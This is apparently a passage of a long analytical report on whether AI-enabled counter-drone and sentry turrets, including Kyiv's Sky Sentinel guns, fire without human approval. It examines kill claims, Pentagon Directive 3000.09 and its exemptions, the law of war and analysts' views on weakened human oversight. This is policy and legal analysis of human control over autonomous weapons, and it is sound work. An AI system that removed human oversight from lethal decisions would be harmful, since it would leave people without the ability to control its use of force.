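Only the last account clearly describes a person in the loop, and nothing in it suggests that the compact turret is the model in Kyiv. "Fire control" usually means the calculations needed to hit a target, so the term doesn't show who gives permission to fire. "Simply monitors" sounds like a human on the loop, but it may describe only the aiming, because the same sentence contrasts monitoring with keeping a drone in the sights by hand.

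Kabachynskyi's "All on its own" is the most direct claim that the gun fires without approval, but it is 17 months older than the latest account and comes from an article about a prototype for which the government was raising money. In the article, "itself" means that a soldier does not have to aim the turret by hand, so a soldier may still have to press a button.

*В Киеве установили зенитные турели с ИИ* (Есина, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, makes the rival claim that a neural network would decide when to open fire. The only source it cites for this is a Ukrainian adviser's announcement, and the newspaper has an interest in making the people of Kyiv fear the guns.

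The public record therefore does not show whether Kyiv's turrets wait for approval, fire unless a supervisor stops them, or change mode during an attack. Advance authorisation would be easier to defend in Kyiv than in most places, because Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022. But UNITED24 Media lists interceptor drones and crewed aircraft among the city's other defences. It says that Sky Sentinel has to distinguish birds from Shaheds, but does not explain how the gun distinguishes Ukrainian interceptors from Russian drones. If the gun fires by itself, some other arrangement has to keep interceptors out of its line of fire.

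### What the turrets have shot down

On 5 October 2026 the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that automated turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports that Ihnat had doubted such guns could hit fast drones until combat results convinced him. He also stressed their limited range. These admissions make his claim somewhat more credible, but he did not say how many drones the turrets had shot down.

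Russia had launched about 100 such drones in two nights, according to УНН's *У Повітряних силах заявили про перші збиття реактивних дронів рф з турелей* (2026). If the turrets shot down five of them, they stopped about one in twenty. That share would not be the turrets' hit rate, because most of the other drones may never have come within range of one.

At the end of the month the defence ministry gave larger figures. It said automated turrets had destroyed more than 60 targets in Ukraine's private air-defence project, in which companies provide their own crews, and dozens of drones over Kyiv in the previous month alone (Укрінформ, *Приватна ППО знищила вже понад 60 цілей за допомогою автоматизованих турелей*, 2026).

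The first figure is doubtful. Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, points out that on 14 October the ministry had given the same number for all private teams. Censor.NET's *Private air defense companies have already shot down more than 50 aerial targets* gave an earlier count of just over 50 kills in nearly 400 shifts for all private crews. Unless turrets made almost every kill, the ministry seems to have credited them with the whole project's kills.

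The claim that the turrets shot down "dozens" of drones over Kyiv is plausible. If "dozens" means about 36, the 12 turrets shot down an average of three each that month. Russia launched 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, or about 7,000 a month, so the turrets account for a small part of the defence. They could still be worth their price, because a jet-powered drone costs about as much as a turret and can destroy something far more expensive.

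The ministry's figures do not include the bullets that missed. *У Києві вже працюють автоматичні турелі* (Андрійко, 2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, warned residents to stay away from windows during air raids, partly because those bullets fall on the city. Khrapchynskyi told NV that the turrets do not fire towards apartments and that falling debris is a danger whatever brings a drone down. Both can be right, but a gun that shoots at low-flying drones also sends bullets that miss over the city at low angles. Preventing the gun from firing in certain directions would reduce that risk without anyone having to judge each shot, but it would also leave gaps that an attacker could learn to use.

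### What the UN report on Libya established

Many articles describe an attack in Libya in 2020 as the first time an autonomous weapon hunted people. The claim comes from a few sentences in a 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts. The panel wrote that drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

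The second statement describes what the weapons could do but does not establish that a Kargu-2 did it in Libya. The panel did not identify anyone killed or wounded by one. The phrase "remotely engaged" suggests that people controlled at least some of the attacks. The Kargu-2's maker, STM, said that an operator has to choose the target. STM had an interest in saying so, but the panel's wording does not disprove its claim. As with the SGR-A1 border gun, later accounts reported that a mode had been used when the original statement established only that it was available.

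### The errors that nobody counts

Governments investigate when a weapon hits the wrong target, but not when an operator refuses to fire at a friendly aircraft and it lands safely. In nearly all of the best-documented cases, therefore, a person mistakenly approved firing or nobody approved it. These cases can't be used to estimate how often operators prevent mistakes.

Near misses can also go unreported. The public knows that the Gettysburg fired at a second Super Hornet mainly because it had shot down the first, which the Navy could hardly hide. If both missiles had missed, the episode might have stayed secret. The Navy still took almost a year to publish its investigation and removed the names of those responsible. Ukraine has an even stronger reason for secrecy, since an account of a turret firing at a friendly interceptor would help Russia learn how the gun recognises its targets.

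Makers publish kill figures to win sales, UNITED24 to attract donations, and air forces to reassure the people they defend. None of these figures show how many kills an operator approved, or how many times an operator stopped the gun from firing at something harmless.

An air force could collect the missing numbers by logging every alarm, the operator's response and what the object turned out to be. Some of the equipment already exists. The recordings that revealed the mistake on the Vincennes would also have captured the events if Rogers had held fire, but the Navy would have had little reason to examine them if no airliner had been shot down.

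## Military policy and law on removing the human decision

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, allows guns that select their own targets and fire without human approval. It requires senior officials to review some of these guns in advance but exempts others from that review, probably including most counter-drone guns that defend a base. The laws of war bind every state but are less specific, and lawyers disagree about whether they require a person to approve each shot.

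### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. Because the rule includes commanders, who may exercise their judgment hours before the gun fires, an advance authorisation can count as human judgment even though nobody has judged any particular drone.

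The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. That is a fair reason not to set the same rule for missile defence and border posts, but the lack of a definition makes a breach very hard to prove.

The directive's other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask an operator for more input. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. Such a rule might have helped the Patriot crew near Karbala in 2003, whose launchers fired when headquarters had only told the crew to get them ready. Developers must also reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels",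 but the directive sets no figure.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The first review covers the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The second covers the test results, the training, the final legal review and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended.

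A gun with both an automatic mode and an approval mode counts as autonomous for this purpose, so it needs the review unless an exemption applies, even if the unit using it normally waits for approval. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are "intended" to work autonomously, so a maker could argue that a gun is exempt because its automatic mode is a test feature that nobody intends to use in the field.

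An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Adding people to a target list that had contained only drones would surely require one. It is harder to judge whether a software update would. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, warn that small changes to training data can significantly change a program's behaviour, and that testing a new version can take longer than developing the next one. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that evidence for the review accumulates during development.

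DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons. Without a list of approvals and refusals, outsiders know little about how strict the review is and cannot tell whether officials ever reject a weapon.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, and the six approvals it requires, at the request of any one of the officials who conduct it. The waiver removes the check by senior officials outside the weapon's own programme, but not the rule on human judgment or the duty to follow the law of war. The previous version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 text drops that restriction, but a separate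 clause still requires the armed services to review the legality of these weapons, so the change may make little difference.

### Why drones and people fall under different rules

The exemption that matters most for counter-drone guns covers supervised weapons used for local defence of a base, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A supervisor must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", and the targets must be materiel (equipment and supplies).

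People are not materiel, so a gun that selects people falls outside the exemption. The 2012 version explicitly excluded "selecting humans as targets". Both versions require the senior review for such a gun but do not forbid it, so it could enter service if the officials approved it. Limiting the exemption to materiel may not protect people inside a target, since a crewed speedboat or helicopter is also equipment.

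Suppose a base has two identical turrets, each with a machine gun, a thermal camera and an operator who must approve every target. One is used against drones and the other against intruders at the fence. A technician then changes the same setting on both so that they fire unless the operator stops them. After the change, only the fence turret needs the senior review, provided the counter-drone turret is used as the exemption requires.

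| How the armed forces intend to use the gun | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It waits for approval and has no automatic mode | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| It fires at drones in a sudden attack on a staffed base, unless a supervisor stops it | No | Supervised local defence against materiel |
| It does the same, but nobody can stop it | Yes | The exemption requires supervision |
| It fires at people crossing the base's fence, unless a supervisor stops it | Yes | People are not materiel |
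| It fires at drones attacking a deployed uncrewed truck, unless a supervisor stops it | No | A separate exemption covers uncrewed vehicles |
| It fires at drones over an empty depot, unless a supervisor stops it | Probably | The exemption for bases requires personnel there |

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles was not in the 2012 version, and it does not require the attack to be sudden or large. It would suit a turret like Edda, which the Army has tested on self-driving trucks. But a fast drone crosses Edda's range in about three seconds, and a remote operator who takes two seconds to react can hardly supervise the gun. Whether such a gun qualifies would depend on how officials interpret "unacceptable levels of damage", and they might interpret it generously if the gun only ever destroys cheap drones.

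Exempt guns still need testing and a legal review. Officials must also record why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. The directive forbids using or modifying a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. A commander who reset an exempt counter-drone gun to fire at infantry without that approval would break the policy, even if the gun allowed the change.

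The directive governs only the American armed forces. Foreign sales go through separate checks on technology security and disclosure. South Korea or the United Arab Emirates could therefore set a Bullfrog turret to fire automatically without senior American officials reviewing that decision, unless the terms of sale or the software prevented it.

### Whether the update ordered in June 2026 has appeared

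On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December. Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as current policy on 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without releasing it. There is no public evidence that an update has removed the review or widened the exemptions.

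The memorandum gives some idea of the direction an update might take. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor with a stop button would satisfy that definition, so an update could follow the memorandum without requiring anyone to approve each target.

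Congress may also set limits. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require weapons to allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or end an engagement, and keep records of how the software selected its targets. This would be stricter than the 2023 directive, under which officials can approve an autonomous weapon with no human supervisor. The draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, which would help because accident reports cover only disasters.

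The bill would still let a gun fire without approval. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, does not explain what that judgment would look like. The bill was then only a committee draft. The Pentagon's independent testing office, which would have to check the weapons, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

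A separate change to American targeting doctrine may matter more in the long run, but the evidence for it is thin. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, relays Western press reports of an internal Pentagon document. The document reportedly describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, but confirms that humans initiate them under current rules. Sputnik has reasons to make American weapons sound alarming. Even if the report is accurate, this is a possible future doctrine and does not give anyone permission to fire.

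### What the counter-drone memos and the new command change

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 is meant to speed up the radio-frequency approvals, safety reviews and software approvals that delay counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Systems that have already passed testing should get permission to run software on military networks in days or weeks instead of months.

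Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. It tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The correction was minor and changed which lawyer forwards completed legal reviews to the department's General Counsel.

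Vincent's accounts of the two memos mention no change to who approves fire at a target and no amendment to Directive 3000.09. The memos could still affect that decision indirectly, because a reviewer who refuses a doubtful gun now has to explain the refusal as a risk, and Vincent describes no matching duty to record the risk of approving a gun too soon. Hegseth also wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The senior review is self-imposed in that no treaty requires it, but many counter-drone guns are already exempt from it.

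Earlier guidance, which Hegseth signed on 8 December 2025, did change the authority of local commanders. It removed limits that had tied defensive action to a base's boundary, ExecutiveGov reports, so commanders can act against drones across a wider area. This gives an operator more time, since the unit can engage a drone sooner. It may also put more civilian aircraft, houses and roads where the gun is allowed to fire, which would make the approval step more useful.

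The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a Pentagon memo of 30 November calls for a commander to be chosen by 7 January 2027 and initial operations to begin on 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

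Despite its name, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, and people may control many of these remotely. The mission statement that Vincent quotes gives the command no power to skip the senior review. The rule against using weapons outside the exemptions would also apply to it as a combatant command. It could still make automatic fire more likely over time, because a senior commander responsible for fielding these weapons quickly would have good reason to ask for fewer restrictions.

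### South Korea's stated policy and China's

South Korea's public position consists mostly of diplomatic statements. At a UN meeting in 2015, its delegation said it was wary of fully autonomous weapons that remove meaningful human control, citing malfunctions, gaps in accountability and ethical concerns. In September 2024, South Korea hosted an international summit on military AI in Seoul and endorsed its "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding document that calls for appropriate human involvement and for measures on human judgment and control over the use of force.

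Neither statement requires a soldier to approve every shot from a border gun. South Korea's general AI law, which took effect in January 2026, exempts systems used only for defence or national security. The best evidence of restraint is therefore the army's plans to automate detection at the border and leave the response to mobile troops.

South Korea could not decide alone to let guns fire at anyone who enters the demilitarised zone. The 1953 armistice forbids hostile acts within, from or against the zone, and the American-led United Nations Command oversees the zone's southern side. Soldiers may still defend themselves, but an order to fire automatically at everyone who enters would be hard to justify as self-defence, because some of those people are defectors or South Korean patrols.

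China's position sounds stricter. In 2018 it told the UN talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it described such weapons by five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, that it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and that it can learn to exceed human expectations.

A sentry gun with an off switch lacks at least one of the characteristics in China's description, even if it selects and shoots people by itself. China could therefore support the ban and still deploy the gun. South Korea's wording is less dramatic, but a gun that fired at people without approval would be much harder to reconcile with it.

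### The legal duties that bind every state

The main rules for attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. South Korea and China are parties to it, but the United States and Israel are not. Both non-parties accept that the basic rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind them as customary law, though they dispute some details.

The principle of distinction requires forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. A gun that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful in a place with no civilians, because its lawfulness depends on how a force uses it as well as on what it can do. Whether an order to fire at anyone inside the perimeter complies with distinction therefore depends on how well the commander knows who might be there.

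Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Counter-drone guns in a city such as Kyiv may harm civilians even when they identify every drone correctly, because bullets that miss may come down on a street. Firing may still be proportionate if the drone is about to hit a power station, but is much less likely to be if the drone is a decoy heading for an empty field. Whoever sets the gun to automatic has to consider both cases in advance.

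Precautions are practical steps that reduce mistakes. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target and must choose methods that limit civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A loudspeaker on a border gun helps meet this last duty, at least when the person being warned has time to respond.

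Long before anyone fires a new weapon, parties to the protocol must determine whether the weapon, or a new method of using one, would break international law in some or all circumstances. Whether this duty is also customary law is less certain. Wood and Hamilton note that the United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, and that they are separate from the senior review under Directive 3000.09. The senior review assesses whether the weapon meets Pentagon policy, rather than whether a force could use it lawfully. If a gun passed a legal review on the basis that an operator approved each target, it ought to have another legal review before it fires without that approval, because the change alters how it attacks.

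### Whether the law requires approval of each shot

No treaty on the conduct of war states that a person must approve every shot. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* holds that the rules impose duties on people and do not require a weapon to make legal judgments. On this reading, a commander could meet those duties when switching the gun on, by choosing the place, the period and the targets with enough care. Existing practice supports this reading. Navies have used the Phalanx in automatic mode for decades, and homing torpedoes can find a target after launch, yet other states have not treated these weapons as unlawful in themselves.

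Supporters of a stricter reading argue that people can fulfil the same duties only if they know about the particular attack. Proportionality depends on who is near the target when the gun fires, which a commander may not know six hours earlier. The duty to call off an attack also seems to make sense only if somebody is watching, or could at least find out that the situation has changed. On this view, a commander who sets a gun to automatic and goes to sleep has handed over a judgment that the law requires a person to make.

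Much of the disagreement is over how much firing counts as one "attack". The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but does not specify whether one attack is a single burst of fire or a whole morning's defence of a base. If every burst is an attack, each needs its own judgment, and advance authorisation becomes very hard to justify. A commander can judge the whole morning's defence once if it counts as a single attack. Military lawyers have traditionally treated operations with many shots as one attack, but they had in mind soldiers who could each decide not to fire.

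In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. This would allow a supervised automatic gun against drones but not an automatic sentry against people. The ICRC asked for new treaty rules, which suggests that it did not think existing law was clear enough. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro likewise call the present framework "contested and incomplete" in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (2026).

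The permissive reading is more convincing for drones than for people. In closed airspace, a commander can know in advance that almost any small drone is hostile, and shooting one down by mistake may harm nobody. At a fence, a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and a commander who gave the order that morning cannot foresee when that will happen. If an operator is already watching the screen and the intruder is ten minutes away, requiring the operator's approval is also a feasible precaution, so removing that step would be hard to defend even if no rule mentions it.

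### International talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN treaty on certain conventional weapons, and set up a formal group of government experts in 2016. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but not met their main goals, partly because states still disagreed about what counts as such a weapon.

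The experts' latest mandate was to formulate elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text that nearly all the others accept. Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty. At the end of the year, no treaty specific to autonomous weapons was in force, and the general laws of war still applied.

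A draft the group discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the American phrase about appropriate levels of judgment, this wording could allow a commander to authorise fire in advance. A treaty with this wording could require better limits on an automatic gun without requiring anyone to approve each target.

The United States and China also discussed military AI when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account included a more general line about keeping AI under human control.

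Bessent's account is therefore evidence of what one American official understood the leaders to mean. It gives neither side a text to enforce. Even if both leaders used those words, "involved" would cover the operator who approves each shot, the supervisor with a stop button and the commander who switched the gun on the night before. The two countries' presidents had been more specific in November 2024, when they affirmed, in a statement the White House published, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

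### What an army would have to change, in order

An army that wanted to remove human approval to fire lawfully would begin with its rules of engagement. Rules that let a soldier respond to a hostile act or hostile intent rely on the soldier to recognise one. For an automatic gun, commanders have to define these in terms its sensors can measure, such as a small drone flying towards the base inside closed airspace. This can work for many drones. At a fence, sensors can easily measure whether someone "crosses the line and ignores a challenge", but a frightened defector might do this as well as an attacker.

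The army then has to decide who may switch the gun to automatic, and for how long. A general could keep that authority, which would make careless use less likely but might leave a base waiting for permission as the drones arrived. Delegating it to captains is faster, but lets many more people authorise fire. The order to switch to automatic should expire by itself, because a crew may forget to switch the gun back after a long night of attacks. It should also be separate from any order to prepare, given what happened at Karbala.

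Review comes next, since reviewers learn from the rules of engagement and the delegated authority how the army means to use the gun. Lawyers and testers need to examine the automatic mode with the same software, sensors and targets that the unit will use. In the United States, a gun for use against people would also need the six senior approvals or a waiver. A counter-drone gun within the exemption would need only the ordinary tests and legal review, plus a written explanation of why it was exempt. This is the largest doctrinal difference between the two guns, and an army that bought one turret for both jobs could overlook it.

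Training has to change because the gun will fire if its supervisor hesitates. Supervisors need to practice stopping it on incomplete information, including in exercises where the software is wrong. A short course on the control panel would not meet the American directive's standard. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive requires training and doctrine that help operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits in realistic conditions.

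Before the army uses automatic fire, it has to settle who answers for a wrongful shot. The commander who authorised it is the obvious person, but may have relied reasonably on a test report, and the supervisor may have had half a second to react. A criminal court would usually need proof of intent or recklessness, so it might convict nobody. The state would still be responsible for what its forces did and might owe compensation. To discipline anyone, or to correct the fault before the gun fires again, investigators would need a record of who switched on automatic fire, what limits they set and how the software classified the target.

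## How analysts judge the remaining distance

Analysts disagree about how far current guns are from firing without human approval, partly because they measure different things. Some look at what engineers would have to change, some at what lawyers and commanders would have to accept, and some at how often an operator's approval changes the outcome. They also disagree on the separate question of whether armies should drop the approval step.

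### The case that the step is small

Noah Tan observes in Just Security that some weapons can now work entirely by themselves, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* makes a similar point about some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target. Operators usually approve the strikes, but the drones appear able to strike without approval.

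Tan's examples include Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. The quadcopters could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal, and could identify and rank targets with their own cameras. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, which was almost the only step left for a person.

This judgement covers only the technical work needed to make a weapon fire unaided. For guns the evidence is good, since the Phalanx has had an automatic mode for decades and DoDAAM first built its Korean turret to fire by itself. These examples do not show that a gun would fire at the right target. Tan accepts that armed forces often hold weapons back because of real technical weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking and unexpected interactions with the surroundings.

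Policy may also be less of an obstacle than many officers think. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who said in 2021 that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement. General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, believed much the same about weapons used against people. Allen writes that no Pentagon policy contained such a rule, and that the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive exempted the kind of counter-drone weapon Pelini was working on from senior review. Officers who believe a ban exists are unlikely to ask manufacturers for an automatic mode, so correcting that belief could bring automatic guns closer without new engineering or a change of policy.

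### The case that it is large

Other analysts consider what an army would need before it could use the automatic mode responsibly. *War Without Oversight*, a book reviewed by the Australian Army Research Centre, finds that even if engineers could build unsupervised weapons, forces could not use them in line with legal and operational expectations. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's current directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Tan's scattered tank formation raises the problem of command responsibility, because it is unclear whether a commander who approved the attack would be answerable for what the drones did after the formation broke up.

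These judgements are mostly about doctrinal distance and the harder part of technical distance, which is replacing the operator's knowledge of who or what the target is. Published recognition tests support them for guns aimed at people and, to a lesser extent, for guns that must tell friendly drones from hostile ones.

The Australian reviewer usefully objects that the book concentrates on unsupervised weapons. Armies are moving towards narrower automatic functions with a person in or on the loop. The book's finding could therefore be right and still not apply to the next likely step, a counter-drone gun that fires unless somebody presses a stop button.

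Allen offers a different kind of evidence that the distance is large. By 2022, ten years after the Pentagon created its senior review, no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through it. Allen treats this as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review is. But Allen's article also shows that some officers wrongly believed policy banned autonomous weapons, and officers who believed that would not have applied however easy the review was.

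The two judgements are compatible, because a technician might switch a fence gun to automatic mode in minutes even though the trials and legal review needed to justify the change could take years.

### Whether approval already counts for little

A third judgement is that armies have already partly removed the human decision to fire, without announcing it. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defence systems and made detailed studies of four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. They conclude that in some situations human control has become "effectively meaningless". This judgement concerns practical distance, meaning how much a person's decision still affects the result.

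Bode and Watts describe a gradual change in the crew's role. Each software update gave the machine a little more of the work, until the crew was watching the weapon rather than controlling it. Watching is either too dull to hold anyone's attention or, during an attack, too much for anyone to follow. They argue that states have come to treat this reduced role as normal by using such systems for decades.

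A legal requirement for human control can mean little. Since 1987, for example, American law has barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". According to Bode and Watts, nobody has defined an affirmative human decision. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, thought that in practice little more than a "warm body" at the control station would satisfy the requirement.

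Bode and Watts propose a stricter test of control. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, and must know enough about the situation. The operator must also be able to question the system's output, for example by consulting an outside source, and to call off the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado met almost none of these conditions.

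But they studied failures, so they cannot tell from their cases how often a crew's doubts prevented one. There is a hint in their own evidence that this happened. A reporter who spent the 2003 invasion with Patriot batteries described crews who saw nonexistent incoming missiles on their screens and wondered whether to believe them. Most of those false tracks evidently did not lead to a launch at a friendly aircraft. The crews may have rejected them, or the tracks may have vanished before anyone had to decide.

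The Vincennes case fits the conclusion poorly. Bode and Watts contrast the Patriot crews, who trusted their system too much, with the cruiser's crew, who trusted theirs too little. They write that the ship's instruments correctly showed the airliner descending, but the airliner was actually climbing. The cruiser crew's control was disastrous, but it decided the outcome, so it was hardly meaningless in the sense of making no difference.

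Several of the short-range systems that analysts list reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing, which leaves an operator almost no time to think. Those times are for automatic mode, so they are evidence that a human veto is weak. If the gun has to wait for approval, the operator can take longer, at the risk of firing too late.

Bode and Watts acknowledge the limits of their sources, which are mainly manufacturers' publicity, official fact sheets, think-tank studies and news reports. They did not know the rules of engagement and warn that crews may never use some of the automatic functions in the catalogue. The word "autonomous" can also mislead, because in air defence it sometimes means only that a battery can work without a connection to the rest of the network.

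Findings about missile batteries may apply only partly to guns. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one type of military system do not always transfer to another, and that critics should name the system they mean. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide is a fair model for the operator of a counter-drone gun, who may have even less time, but a poor one for a border guard with ten minutes, a loudspeaker and a telephone.

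Bode and Watts show that human approval can fail completely and explain convincingly why, but they don't show how often it fails. They want a treaty that would make human control meaningful again, and they don't conclude that armies may as well remove the approval step.

### A reassuring label

In *Humanwashing*, which cites the research on oversight described earlier, Wilson and colleagues compare "human in the loop" to corporate greenwashing because the phrase reassures people without telling them what the human does. They advise asking what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

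Their paper makes a general argument about AI decision systems, such as those used in health care and finance, and contains no new data. One of their main objections is that most decision software has no loop, because the result does not routinely return to the source of the information. This applies less to sentry guns, in which sensors feed a computer, the computer moves the barrel, and the operator is connected through an extension of that circuit. The arrangement is similar to one in an early drawing of a remotely supervised machine, which they reproduce as a genuine example of a loop.

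Their point about incentives applies better. European data-protection law gives people certain rights only over decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company can avoid those duties by adding a person who does very little. The Pentagon's directive creates a similar incentive. A gun that requires an operator to press a button for every target is semi-autonomous and exempt from the senior review, however little the operator knows. A maker could therefore satisfy the rule with a console that the operator can barely use.

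### The CSIS report's two verdicts

In their 2026 CSIS report on autonomy, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande seem to say both that no one has fielded full autonomy and that Russia has. They write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the weapon itself rather than in the software that commands it. Later they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

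Both sentences can be true if they use different standards. Bondar and Mande would call a drone autonomous end to end only if, given a goal, it could plot its own course without satellite navigation, find and recognise a target, and choose how to attack it. The later sentence makes sense under a standard closer to the Pentagon's, which a drone could meet by selecting and engaging targets by itself, even if it failed the stricter one.

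Their example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. They say Russia has "come closest" to end-to-end autonomy with it, but they call the drone "fully autonomous" in the same sentence. Tan is more careful, attributing the word "autonomous" to Ukrainian intelligence and writing that the drone can "reportedly" select and attack targets. Neither article describes wreckage or flight data that would show whether a person or the drone chose a particular target.

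Bondar and Mande use the first sentence to counter what they call marketing noise, and the second to persuade the United States to start experimenting before it falls behind. A reader who saw only the second would get a much more alarming picture.

The choice of standard matters even more for a gun than for a drone. A turret bolted to a guard post does not have to plan a route or navigate, so half of the demanding standard does not apply to it. The Phalanx in automatic mode has met the Pentagon's test for autonomy since 1980.

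### One gun under six definitions

The answer changes with the definition. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, counts a sentry gun as out of the loop once somebody activates it, even though a commander could switch it off, because a person watches and reacts much more slowly than the machine. The entry acknowledges that the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop is one of degree.

By contrast, the British Ministry of Defence in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It could then truthfully say that Britain had no such weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) criticises definitions of this kind, which let a government reject autonomous weapons without giving up any weapon it owns. The ministry has since softened the wording.

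Lundgren and Wood also report that in 2026 the UN expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by their operator. They find this too broad, because debris from a drone can kill somebody on the ground. Under this definition, an automatic counter-drone gun over a city would be a lethal autonomous weapon even if it never aimed at a person.

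The table applies these definitions to the same gun, which fires at targets by itself while a supervisor holds a stop button.

| Definition | Is the gun autonomous? |
|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | Yes, as an operator-supervised weapon |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Yes, and lethal if its fire can kill |
| *Warfare* | Yes, and out of the loop despite the stop button |
| British Ministry of Defence, 2017 | No, because it does not understand intent |
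| CSIS's end-to-end standard | Probably not, because people choose its position and how it strikes |
| Lundgren and Wood's base definition | Yes, but the label needs more detail |

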